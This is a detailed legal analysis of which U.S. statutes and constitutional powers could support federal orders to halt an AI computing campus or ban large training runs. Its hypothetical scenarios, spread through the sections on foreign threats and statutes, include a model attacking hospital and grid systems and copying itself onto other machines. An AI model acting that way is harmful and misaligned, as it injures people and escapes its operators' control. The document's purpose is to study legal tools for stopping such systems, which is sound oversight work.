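Gorsuch sees the doctrine as protecting the Constitution's grant of lawmaking power to Congress. He compares an agency to an agent acting for somebody else, who needs explicit permission to do anything unusual. In the Supreme Court's tariff case, he traced the idea to a 1786 English decision about a company of knife-makers. Parliament had given the company broad power to regulate its members, but the judges held that it could not seize a member's badly made forks, because Parliament had not expressly granted a power of forfeiture. Gorsuch also worries that if a court wrongly finds a power in a doubtful statute, Congress can hardly take it back, since the President can veto the attempt.

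Barrett thinks clear authorization matters because of how people ordinarily understand instructions. She imagines a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but most people would say the parent had not agreed to it. They might think differently if the parent had left park tickets on the counter or mentioned a large budget for the weekend. In the same way, Barrett expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself, but she accepts indirect clues that it has delegated one. She objects to rejecting a statute's most natural meaning just because Congress could have been clearer.

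Gorsuch replied that rollercoasters are plainly fun, so common sense about the word "fun" cannot explain why people object to the trip. They object, he argued, because they already believe that babysitters need permission for unusual things. If one parent had left the children with the other, nobody would mind. He has a point about where the intuition comes from, but it does not settle the disagreement between the two of them over how explicit the permission must be.

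Kagan rejects any special demand for clarity. She reads the statute's words in context, with what she calls a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress delegates. Her dissent in *West Virginia* argued that Congress writes broad laws so that agencies can deal with new and serious problems. In the tariff case, she reached the majority's result without relying on the doctrine. Gorsuch suggested that she had all but adopted it, which she denied.

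These theories often lead to the same result. The majority in *Nebraska* said that the loan plan failed on the statute's text alone, as Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine* explains. According to SCOTUSblog, Barrett wrote that the doctrine "reinforces" that conclusion but "is not necessary" to it. A government lawyer should therefore expect to argue first about the statute's ordinary meaning, whichever theory the justices hold.

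The three approaches can lead to different results when the text favors the agency without being explicit. Suppose the invented statute also set aside $200 million to compensate operators for computing time lost to safety measures. Barrett could treat the fund like the parent's weekend budget, since Congress would be unlikely to pay for lost computing time unless it expected some machines to be shut off. Kagan would probably find the fund close to decisive. Gorsuch might still ask where the act says that the Secretary may stop anything. The fund would not help the case for Order B under any of the three approaches, and might weaken it, because $200 million would cover less than a week of lost computing time at a single 1-gigawatt campus.

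Suppose instead that the act had whole chapters on dangerous models, so that "safe operation" clearly included harm that models cause elsewhere. Kagan might then uphold Order B as a broad response to a large problem. Gorsuch would very likely reject it, because the act would still not specifically authorize a ban on training runs. Barrett is the hardest to predict. The chapters would show that Congress cared about models, but she would want some sign that Congress meant to leave a decision of this size to the Secretary.

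The agency should plan for a court that demands clear authorization from Congress. In the February 2026 tariff case, six of the nine justices accepted the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to the tariffs, and the three dissenters accepted it but thought the statute was clear enough to satisfy it.

### Whether an order to one company can be major

The Secretary's strongest argument is that Order A is too small and too ordinary to need special permission. It covers one site for three days, after a documented incident, and costs less than a thousandth of what the loan plan would have. Each of the six cases that agencies lost involved a program for an entire industry or for millions of people. The Court has also left narrower powers in place while rejecting broad ones. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, it approved targeted workplace rules in advance. In *Utility Air*, it refused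 to let EPA extend its permit programs to millions of small sites, but allowed it to require greenhouse gas controls at large plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. Even that narrower power covered plants that produced about 83 percent of the greenhouse gases from all fixed sources.

The company's strongest reply is that a judge should assess the power the Secretary claims, rather than the single order before the court. If "measures" includes switching off any computer whenever the Secretary thinks it necessary, the Secretary could issue a second order to the company and identical orders to every other developer. Five copies of Order A with no end dates would come close to Order B.

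Older cases support this reply better than the recent ones do. In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered a single candy maker to stop selling candy within Illinois by a kind of lottery. The order was small, but the Supreme Court rejected it, partly because the Commission's reading would have given it control over countless local businesses. Both *West Virginia* and Gorsuch's tariff opinion cite the case. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit invoked the major questions doctrine against a license for one private nuclear waste site. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025 because the challengers had no right to sue over the license, so it did not decide whether a single facility can raise a major question.

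*Utility Air* also helps the company. EPA had promised to start with only the largest emitters, but the majority gave that promise no weight because the statute contained no such limit. The Secretary would make the same mistake by telling the judge that nobody plans to use the power beyond Order A.

The Secretary needs a limit that comes from the statute's words, and a reasonable one is available. The law concerns the "safe operation" of "facilities", so a measure must respond to something unsafe in how a particular facility operates, and must last only as long as "necessary" to deal with it. On that reading, the Secretary can stop a campus whose cooling system has caught fire, but cannot ban training runs at sites where nothing has gone wrong. A judge could therefore uphold Order A without approving anything like Order B.

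With that limit, Order A probably falls outside the doctrine if it follows a physical failure at the site. The doctrine is much more likely to apply if the order follows an attack by a model, because the order would then depend on the same broad meaning of "safe operation" as Order B. The company could then fairly argue that the Secretary was asking the judge to approve both orders.

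## Whether an emergency or national security claim changes the answer

If a model had attacked a hospital, the government would call the shutdown an emergency measure, and probably a national security measure too. Its lawyers would ask the court to set the major questions doctrine aside on that basis. They might also look for a statute written for emergencies, most obviously the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the President can use IEEPA to control dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have mostly used it for sanctions.

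The government made both emergency and national security arguments in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. It lost, but the Court's reasoning leaves more room for a halt order than the result suggests.

### The tariff case

In early 2025 President Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. He cited IEEPA to impose a 25 percent duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods, a 10 percent duty on most Chinese goods, and later a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Seven small businesses and 12 states sued in two cases.

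IEEPA does not mention tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. The government admitted that a President has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the tariffs depended entirely on those two words.

Six justices held that the phrase does not cover tariffs. Many statutes let agencies "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that power included taxing. IEEPA also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. None of the other powers listed beside "regulate" raises money.

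| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | View of the major questions doctrine in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the government has no clear authorization |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | No | The Court does not need it, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh | Yes | It does not apply to foreign affairs, and IEEPA is clear enough anyway |

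Only the parts of Roberts's opinion that a majority joined are binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. His discussion of emergencies and foreign affairs had three votes.

### Emergencies and foreign affairs

Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes. The government had already argued for one in the student loan case, where it said that the whole point of an emergency law was to let officials respond to the unforeseen. Roberts quoted a 1952 warning by Justice Robert Jackson that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. Roberts added that Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one against the President's wishes.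 Kavanaugh replied that either house can refuse to fund what the President is doing.

In Roberts's view, then, a real disaster does not lower the standard for finding that a statute grants a power. It still matters to other questions, such as whether the facts meet the statute's conditions and whether a 72-hour stop was a sensible response.

Roberts said a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine made little sense for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, but he left open "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch went further in the government's favor. He wrote that the doctrine does not apply when a President uses only the President's own constitutional powers, and may have less force where those powers overlap with Congress's. His main example of overlap is command of the armed forces.

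Kavanaugh would exempt foreign affairs statutes from the major questions doctrine altogether. He pointed out that the Court had never before applied it to one. By his count, at most three justices would apply it there, his own group of three would not, and Kagan's group does not accept the doctrine at all. He concluded that the question is at least open.

Because of that count, an order under a domestic safety statute would probably have to satisfy the major questions doctrine, while the same order under IEEPA might not. But the government would first have to persuade Kavanaugh's group that closing a computing facility in Ohio is a foreign affairs matter. Kavanaugh accepted that foreign policy often has large effects at home, but he stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America.

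### Whether courts should defer

Kavanaugh drew much of his argument from the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith. They argue that a court would misread Congress by demanding precise wording in foreign affairs laws, because Congress writes those laws broadly on purpose and Presidents have used broad emergency powers over foreign trade and property for about a century. Kavanaugh's best example is *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized "necessary and appropriate force" without mentioning detention, but the Court held that the President could detain enemy fighters. Gorsuch answered that detention is a normal part of war, in which the President has constitutional powers of his own.

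An unsigned 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, argues for applying the doctrine to many security measures. Presidents once used IEEPA and similar laws mainly against foreign governments and groups in particular crises, as when President Carter froze Iranian assets to free American hostages. Such crises call for speed, secrecy and expertise, which are the usual reasons for deferring to a President. According to the note, recent Presidents have used the same laws to reshape the American economy, where those reasons are weak. It cites President Biden's decision to block Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel. The government's security review had been inconclusive, and Biden reportedly sided with domestic political advisers over the National Security Advisor and the Secretaries of State and Defense.

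The two sides disagree less about halt orders than about tariffs. If a foreign government were directing an attack from machines on American soil, Order A (the 72-hour stop at one campus) would respond to a particular crisis. Speed and secrecy would matter, and even the note's reasoning would support some deference.

Order B, the ban on the largest training runs, has no end date and would cost American companies tens of billions of dollars. The note's main objection, that Congress should make long-term decisions about American production, applies here, even though the note's examples are of Presidents protecting an industry and Order B would restrain one. The case for deference on Order B is weak, since an indefinite ban leaves plenty of time to ask Congress.

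### Why a ban is easier to defend than a tariff

IEEPA describes the President's powers with nine verbs, including "block", "direct and compel", and "prevent or prohibit", which apply to a list of dealings in foreign-linked property. Justice Kagan counted 11 kinds of dealing, which makes 99 combinations of verb and dealing. One of these, prohibiting the *use* of property, comes close to describing a halt order.

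The majority relied on these verbs in rejecting the tariffs. It said that each lets a President take a distinct action against foreign actors, or against Americans engaged in foreign commerce, such as blocking imports or prohibiting transactions. It called taxing imports "different in kind, not degree". Kavanaugh found it odd that a President could now block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them.

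The oddity helps a government that wants to stop something, because it can cite "prohibit" and avoid the dispute over "regulate". It could not use IEEPA to charge developers a fee for each large training run, even though that policy is milder, because a fee that raises revenue looks like a tax.

The word "block" suits Order A especially well. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress added a power to block dealings "during the pendency of an investigation". A President could use it to freeze the machines for 72 hours while investigators worked out who was controlling a model.

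The federal government has also closed an American organization this way before. In 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, over its links to Hamas. A federal appeals court upheld the freeze in 2003 and rejected the charity's argument that Hamas needed a legally enforceable interest in the property.

None of this proves that a large ban would survive. Nobody in *Learning Resources* challenged a ban, and the majority declined to say how far even "regulate" extends. Kavanaugh warned that Roberts's reasoning might rule out import quotas too. In a challenge to Order B, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett could accept that "prohibit" authorizes bans and still doubt that Congress had used a sanctions law to give the president control of an American industry.

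### The foreign threat

IEEPA covers only an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. The President may use its powers only against the threat named in the emergency declaration, and must declare a new emergency before using them against a new threat.

A foreign intelligence service that stole a model and used it against hospitals would plainly qualify as a foreign threat. If an American company's model attacked a hospital because of a flaw in its training, the source of the threat would be in the United States. The government could argue that foreign hackers might exploit the same flaw, but that would be a different threat from the attack that prompted the order.

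Judges rarely question a President's decision to declare an emergency, but they do review what officials do under it. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), three people who made a living from TikTok videos challenged a ban on business dealings with the Chinese-owned app. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that it could review whether the Commerce Department's action stayed within IEEPA. The plaintiffs also argued that the ban did not respond to the emergency it relied on, which the President had declared a year earlier over foreign technology in general. The judge did not need to decide that point. A company could make the same argument if the government based a halt order on an old emergency.

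### A US-owned campus with one foreign tenant

The President's power is also limited to property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals "has any interest". Suppose an American company owns a 1-gigawatt campus and rents one 50-megawatt hall to a developer from Singapore, while American developers use the rest.

The government's most ambitious argument would be that the lease gives the tenant an interest in the campus, so the President can prohibit anyone from using any of it. "Any interest" is broad, and the Holy Land case supports a generous reading. Section 205 of IEEPA also lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions", an express delegation of the kind that *Loper Bright* left in place. The President could try defining "interest" to include a whole building when a foreigner rents part of it.

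The company would answer that the relevant property is only the rented hall and the tenant's own equipment, data and models. On a broader reading, the President could close an office tower because of a foreign-owned café on its ground floor. The company would add that a power to define a word does not include the power to change its meaning, as the Sixth Circuit held against the FCC. The narrower reading is more likely to prevail, because the broader one would turn a sanctions law into a general power over American business.

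What the order could stop would then depend on where the danger came from:

- **The tenant's model is attacking hospitals for a foreign government.** The President could very probably stop the tenant's hall. At 5 percent of the campus, three days would idle about $4.5 million of equipment time, compared with $90 million for the whole site.
- **An American developer's model in the next hall is responsible.** The foreign tenant's presence does not help. Closing the tenant's hall would do nothing about the threat, and the hall with the dangerous model contains no foreign property.
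- **The tenant's model has copied itself onto the American developers' machines.** The government could argue that the copies still belong to the tenant, so its interest has spread with them. That would support stopping the affected machines, and perhaps the whole campus if engineers could not tell which ones were affected.

A site with no foreign tenant may still have foreign links, such as a foreign bank's claim on the chips as security for a loan. Foreign shareholders are a weaker basis, since counting them would cover almost every large listed company. Order B is the hardest to justify on this basis, because it would apply to every large training run whether or not any foreigner had an interest in the machines.

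### Information crossing the border

IEEPA also has an exception for informational materials. Congress added it in 1988 through the Berman Amendment, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. Under the exception, as widened in 1994, the President may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of these materials in any format. The exception does not cover exports that the government controls under certain export control and espionage laws.

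The 2020 TikTok ban is the closest precedent for a halt order, because it would have stopped American companies from hosting the app's services. Two trial courts blocked the ban because it probably violated the Berman Amendment, but they used different tests.

In *Marland*, the judge looked at the ban's effect. It would have stopped more than 100 million American users from exchanging videos with people abroad, and the judge thought it irrelevant that the ban formally covered only dealings between businesses. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, decided in Washington in December 2020, another judge looked at the government's stated aims. These were to stop Chinese propaganda from entering the country and users' data, including their videos, from leaving it, and both concerned information. By contrast, the judge suggested, the government might be able to shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling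 drugs alongside its newspapers, because the lost news would be a side effect of stopping the smuggling.

The Berman Amendment would be little help to a developer challenging an order that stopped only a training run. Training may lead to a product that people abroad will use, but the link is remote. In 1991 an appeals court let the government restrict travel to Cuba even though the restriction kept a businessman from going there to arrange imports of political posters.

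Stopping a model that already serves customers abroad is riskier. The *Marland* test would favor the developer, since a shutdown would end a large exchange of text and images across borders. The government could reply that a chatbot writes each answer for one customer. Under an earlier appeals court decision, the amendment protects mass-produced material but not material made to one buyer's specifications. However, the *Marland* judge considered the platform as a whole rather than single videos, and a developer would ask the court to do the same.

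Under the test in *TikTok Inc.*, the outcome would depend heavily on the government's stated reasons. An order to stop a model from breaking into hospital computers targets conduct, and users lose access to the model's answers only as a side effect. An order to stop a model from giving foreigners instructions for making a weapon targets the information itself and would probably fail unless the export control or espionage exception applied.

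Both decisions were preliminary rulings by single trial judges, so neither binds other courts. They still give a developer with foreign users a good argument at the start of a lawsuit.

### Acting without a statute

If no statute fits, the President might claim a constitutional power to protect the country. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the supply of weapons. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3.

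Courts still use the framework from Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which Kavanaugh summarized in the tariff case. A President's power is strongest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when the President acts against what Congress has said or implied.

Suppose the President ordered an American company to shut down an AI computing campus in the United States that had no foreign tenant, lender or attacker. The government would argue that Congress has been silent about AI shutdowns, which would put the order in the middle category of Justice Jackson's Youngstown framework, where presidential power is uncertain. The company would argue that Congress, in IEEPA, limited the President's emergency economic powers to foreign threats and foreign-linked property, and that the order ignores both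 limits. The company has the stronger argument, although IEEPA has no clause making it the only source of emergency power over business.

The government might try to distinguish *Youngstown* because Truman took over the mills to keep them running, whereas a halt order leaves the owner in possession and stops the work. That distinction is unlikely to help much, because in both cases the President overrides an owner's decision about private property without permission from Congress. Truman lost even though American troops were fighting in Korea.

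The President would have a stronger legal position in halting the government's own computing. If the armed forces rented part of the campus, the President could order them to stop using it immediately. If a foreign military conducted an attack through the campus, the President's powers as commander in chief would also apply. Gorsuch's opinion suggests that the major questions doctrine might then carry less weight in interpreting any statute the government cited.

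## Testing the domestic statutes the government might use

If nothing about a campus is foreign, the government cannot rely on IEEPA and must look to the laws on domestic industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, surveys many of them. It concludes that the government could not build a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models from existing statutes. Among the statutes that might do part of this, it ranks the Defense Production Act as one of the most promising and section 606(c) of the Communications Act as one of the less promising. It does not estimate anyone's chances in court.

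Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act also needs testing, because the Energy Department has already used it to issue orders about data centers. None of the three statutes mentions AI. That omission alone does not defeat a halt order, as the ghost gun case showed, but the statute's text must still cover the order.

### The Defense Production Act expires on December 11

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that factories filled military orders first. The act expires unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has renewed it for months at a time. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A section of a stopgap funding law, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to December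 11. President Trump signed that law in early September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports.

As of December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but it will expire in six days unless Congress extends it again. A House bill would extend it by five years and change some of its terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

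If the Secretary used the act to issue Order A, the 72-hour stop at one campus, on the morning of December 10, the act would expire before the order did, which could decide a case. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's advice to contractors, explains that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but companies continue to perform existing ones. Because a halt order is not a contract, the operator would argue that it ended when the act did.

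A few of the act's provisions never expire. One lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defense with the President's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers could use it to agree on a pause in large training runs. That may be the act's most realistic route to a pause, but it requires the developers' consent.

### Orders to supply something

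Section 101, which appears in the US Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President "require acceptance and performance" of contracts that promote the national defense, ahead of a company's other work, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose. Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" several times, and official guidance says that both powers can be used against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, which would easily include an AI model's attack on a hospital.

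The priority power clearly lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used it to make companies produce masks and ventilators on a government timetable. Another part of the act pays for new capacity. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million for refineries under that part, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In both cases the government was trying to increase supply.

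The Pentagon also wanted to expand the use of a product, Anthropic's Claude models, when it threatened the company with the Defense Production Act in February 2026. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to allow all lawful uses and threatened to invoke the act if it refused. Anthropic refused, but the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the act, so no court had to rule on whether the threat was lawful.

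Anthropic would have had a decent defense. The Commerce Department's rules for the act let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's limits on military use were arguably among those terms. The threat is also of little use to an official who wants to stop a model, because the Pentagon was reading the act as a way to get a product it considered valuable.

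An official might still try to use the priority power to impose a halt. The government could order all of a campus's computing for three days, displacing every other customer, and leave the machines idle. It would have to pay for the time. Commerce's rules, the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also restrict these orders, and one restriction bars an agency from ordering more than it needs. An agency that planned to leave the machines idle would struggle to show that it needed them. The plan would be much easier to defend if investigators needed the machines, for example to trace an ongoing attack.

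### Orders to supply information

President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on a different part of the act. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most capable models to report on their training runs, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order did not name the provision, but the Institute for Law & AI identifies it as section 705, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer or enforce the act. Commerce began requiring reports by late January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before any court had ruled on it.

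Critics said that the act was about production, not restriction. The survey called that argument legally dubious as an attack on the reporting rules, and it was right, because section 705 expressly covers the collection of information. The survey took the order's unusual features more seriously. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed AI in 1994, but the 2023 order required reports indefinitely. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush had complained that using section 705 to gather such data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses.

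A court applying Loper Bright would probably uphold a focused demand for information under section 705, such as where a certain model is running and who can reach it. The demand could not itself shut down a machine, though an official drafting Order A needs the information because the order has to name a site. But section 705 exists to help the President carry out the rest of the act. If the rest of the act does not allow a halt, a company could object to questions whose only purpose is to prepare one.

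### Whether "allocate" can mean "stop"

To order a stop under the Defense Production Act, the government would have to rely on the power to allocate, which section 101 grants in broad terms. The President may allocate facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the President considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Unlike the invented statute, section 101 specifies who decides what is necessary, so it is a far better example of an express delegation.

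Commerce also reads the power broadly in its rules. Under them, one type of allocation order, called a directive, can require a company to stop producing an item or stop using a facility. Another type, called an allotment, caps how much of a resource anyone may devote to a particular use. Order B looks much like an allotment. Commerce wrote the rules before anyone was considering closing AI facilities, so the government could ask for Skidmore respect without seeming to have invented its reading for that purpose.

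The government's best argument is historical. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. It acted under a wartime statute that let the President allocate materials and facilities, in almost the same words as the Defense Production Act of 1950. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to compensate the mine owners. Congress wrote the 1950 act eight years after the mines closed, so a lawyer could fairly argue that Congress knew an official might "allocate" a facility by shutting it.

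The company can persuasively answer that the Board closed the gold mines because something was scarce. To allocate is to decide who gets what when there is not enough for everyone. The Supreme Court recognized this limit in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), a case under the same wartime statute. Officials had cut off a heating oil dealer's supplies for a year because it had broken the rationing rules. The Court upheld the order because sending scarce oil to more reliable dealers was a way of allocating it, but said the case would be quite different if the officials' reasons had nothing to do with distributing oil efficiently.

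A halt order issued because a model is dangerous has nothing to do with distributing computing efficiently, since it does not give the machines to another user. The President's wide discretion over how to allocate does not help the government, because a court would still decide for itself what "allocate" means.

Two changes to the act also favor the company. The original version had a separate title on requisitioning property, which Congress let lapse in the 1950s. This suggests that allocation was never meant to cover every way of taking control of a business. In 1953 Congress also limited the President's power over civilian markets. Under section 101(b), the President may not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that it is scarce, that it is essential to defense, and that ordinary buying would cause real hardship. The government could reply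 that section 101(b) does not apply because computing is a service, not a "material". That may be right, but the amendment still shows that Congress was concerned with shortages of materials needed for defense.

Order A would therefore probably fail under the best reading if its purpose was safety. It might succeed if defense agencies needed the campus's chips or electricity for something else and took them for three days. Order B would probably fail too. The President would have a respectable argument for capping training runs because the military was short of chips, but a poor one for capping them because they were dangerous. Officials could be tempted to cite a chip shortage when their real concern was danger. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let the Commerce Department add a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason was contrived, and a court could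 reject an order here on the same ground.

The major questions doctrine would make all of this harder. The Institute for Law & AI describes licensing AI through section 101 as an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the statute, and notes that nobody has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The Biden administration did not use it even during the pandemic. If "allocate" covers any halt that a President thinks is good for national defense, it covers closing any business in the country, and a judge would want some limit on that. A real shortage would provide a limit for Order A, but nothing in the text provides one for an indefinite, nationwide Order B. The justices who would exempt foreign affairs statutes from the doctrine have not said that the exemption covers every statute with "defense" in its title.

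### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

The Defense Production Act covers "facilities," but its verb is an awkward fit for halting them. The Communications Act of 1934 has the opposite problem. Section 606, titled "War powers of President" in the US Code, lets the President "cause the closing" of things, which is as explicit as Justice Gorsuch could require, but it may not cover AI computing facilities.

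Section 606(c) lets the President close "any station for radio communication". The President must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to protect American neutrality, and must judge the closing necessary for national security or defense. An AI catastrophe could satisfy those conditions, but a frontier compute facility is not a radio station. The President could close a satellite dish or microwave link on its roof, but that would hardly affect a training run inside.

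The section also covers some devices that emit electromagnetic radiation at frequencies from 10 kilocycles to 100,000 megacycles (10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz). AI chips run at a few gigahertz and leak a little radio energy, so a rack of them falls inside that range. But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", which a server rack is not. Congress added that requirement in 1951 to keep an enemy from navigating by radio signals.

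The President may also suspend or amend the FCC's rules for anything that emits electromagnetic radiation, and that part of the sentence has no navigation requirement. The FCC does have emission rules for computers, because they can interfere with radio reception. A President might try to rewrite those rules to prohibit switching on large AI clusters, but section 606(g) bars any amendment that the FCC could not lawfully make itself. A rule that banned servers because of what a model had done, and not because they caused interference, would very likely be beyond the FCC's authority.

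### Communication by wire

Data centers send and receive nearly everything through cables, so the more relevant power is section 606(d), which lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication". Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. The committee report in the Congressional Serial Set treats the existing subsection (c) as a radio power. According to the report, the President had controlled wire systems in the First World War under an authority that was no longer in force. A Justice Department opinion from before the 1951 amendment likewise describes subsection (c) as a power over radio stations.

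The wire power has a much narrower trigger. The President must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States", and an ordinary national emergency or disaster is not enough. Roosevelt (1942) invoked it in March of that year, when the country was at war. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary, overstates the wire power by saying that the President can take control of wire or radio facilities in wartime or "a national emergency".

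If a foreign military were attacking American hospitals through a computing campus in Ohio, the President could proclaim a threat of war, and a judge would be very reluctant to second-guess it. The President would have no grounds for that proclamation if the cause were a malfunction in an American developer's model.

Even after a valid proclamation, the government would need to show that the campus is a facility "for wire communication". The Communications Act defines that phrase broadly, to cover sending writing, signals, pictures and sounds by cable, along with equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". A model that answers customers' questions sends writing by cable. The government could add that a training run depends on thousands of chips exchanging data through cables in the same building.

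But that reading would make every office with a computer network a wire communication facility. It is more natural to read a facility as being "for" wire communication if its purpose is to carry messages, as a telephone exchange's is. The chips in an AI campus compute, and the cables carry work to them. The net neutrality ruling supports this reading, since the Sixth Circuit distinguished carrying data from storing and processing it. A court would probably let the President close the campus's outside network links during a proclaimed threat of war, but not its computing halls.

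Closing the network links would cut a model off from its customers and its victims, but a training run could continue inside the building. It would also be hard to close every link. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, conclude that the legal authorities for forcing a network disconnection are ill suited to the task, untested, or both.

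The penalties are outdated. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, while its equipment time is worth about $30 million a day. Its executives face a greater risk, because an individual can go to prison for a year, or for 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The major questions doctrine would probably matter little to a short closure of one campus's network links, because the statute expressly authorizes closures and the order would follow a proclaimed threat of war. The doctrine would matter a great deal to Order B, which would use a wartime telephone law to ban large training runs. That law has no provision on the size of a computation, so the ban would look very much like the "unheralded power" that led the Court to reject the coal plan in *West Virginia*.

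### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

Cutting off the electricity seems like the simplest way to stop a data center, and the federal government has an emergency power over electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy act during a war or an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". The Secretary may then require, without a hearing or advance notice, "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" that will best meet the emergency.

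The Energy Department used this power on data centers in January 2026, when a severe winter storm strained grids across much of the country. It issued emergency orders in Texas, the Carolinas and the mid-Atlantic region so that grid operators and utilities could call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. The department cited section 202(c) as its authority, and the text supports it, because a shortage was threatened and running a generator is "generation". Air pollution permits usually limit how long a diesel generator may run, but section 202(c) protects an owner who exceeds the limit to comply with an order.

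The January orders helped data centers stay on during an emergency and did not require anyone to stop computing. When a campus switches to its own generators, it leaves more grid power for homes and hospitals, but its chips keep running, as would any dangerous model on them. The orders are therefore closer to a precedent for keeping data centers running than for halting them.

A halt order would require authority to withhold electricity, but every verb in section 202(c) is about supplying it. The government's best argument is that authority to direct "delivery" includes authority to decide who receives no electricity. That is probably correct in a real shortage. If a region were a gigawatt short, the Secretary could order a utility to send households the electricity that would otherwise have gone to a 1-gigawatt campus. But the shortage would be the reason for the order, which should end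 when the shortage does.

The phrase "other causes" probably does not cover a dangerous model. It comes at the end of a list about shortages of electricity and of what it takes to produce it, and courts usually read such a phrase in line with the list before it. A federal appeals court took that view in *Richmond Power & Light v. FERC* (1978), after a city utility had asked for emergency orders to reduce the use of oil in power plants. The court said the section was meant for times when demand for electricity exceeds supply, not for times when supply is adequate but people disapprove of the fuel. The same logic applies when supply is adequate but officials disapprove of what a customer does with the electricity.

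Since May 2025, the Department of Energy has read "emergency" broadly in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, using the section repeatedly to keep old power plants from retiring, starting with a coal plant in Michigan. Those orders all require someone to stand ready to generate power, which is a kind of action the statute authorizes. An order to halt a computing facility would have to stretch both the meaning of "emergency" and the kinds of action the statute allows.

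The government would have a stronger case if the model were attacking the grid. A neighboring provision, section 215A, covers a "grid security emergency", which includes malicious electronic attacks on equipment that the grid depends on. Once the President declares such an emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The orders can reach owners, operators and users of critical electric equipment. An order to disconnect a campus whose machines were attacking power stations would have a fair chance of surviving in court, but the section would not cover a model that was attacking hospitals.

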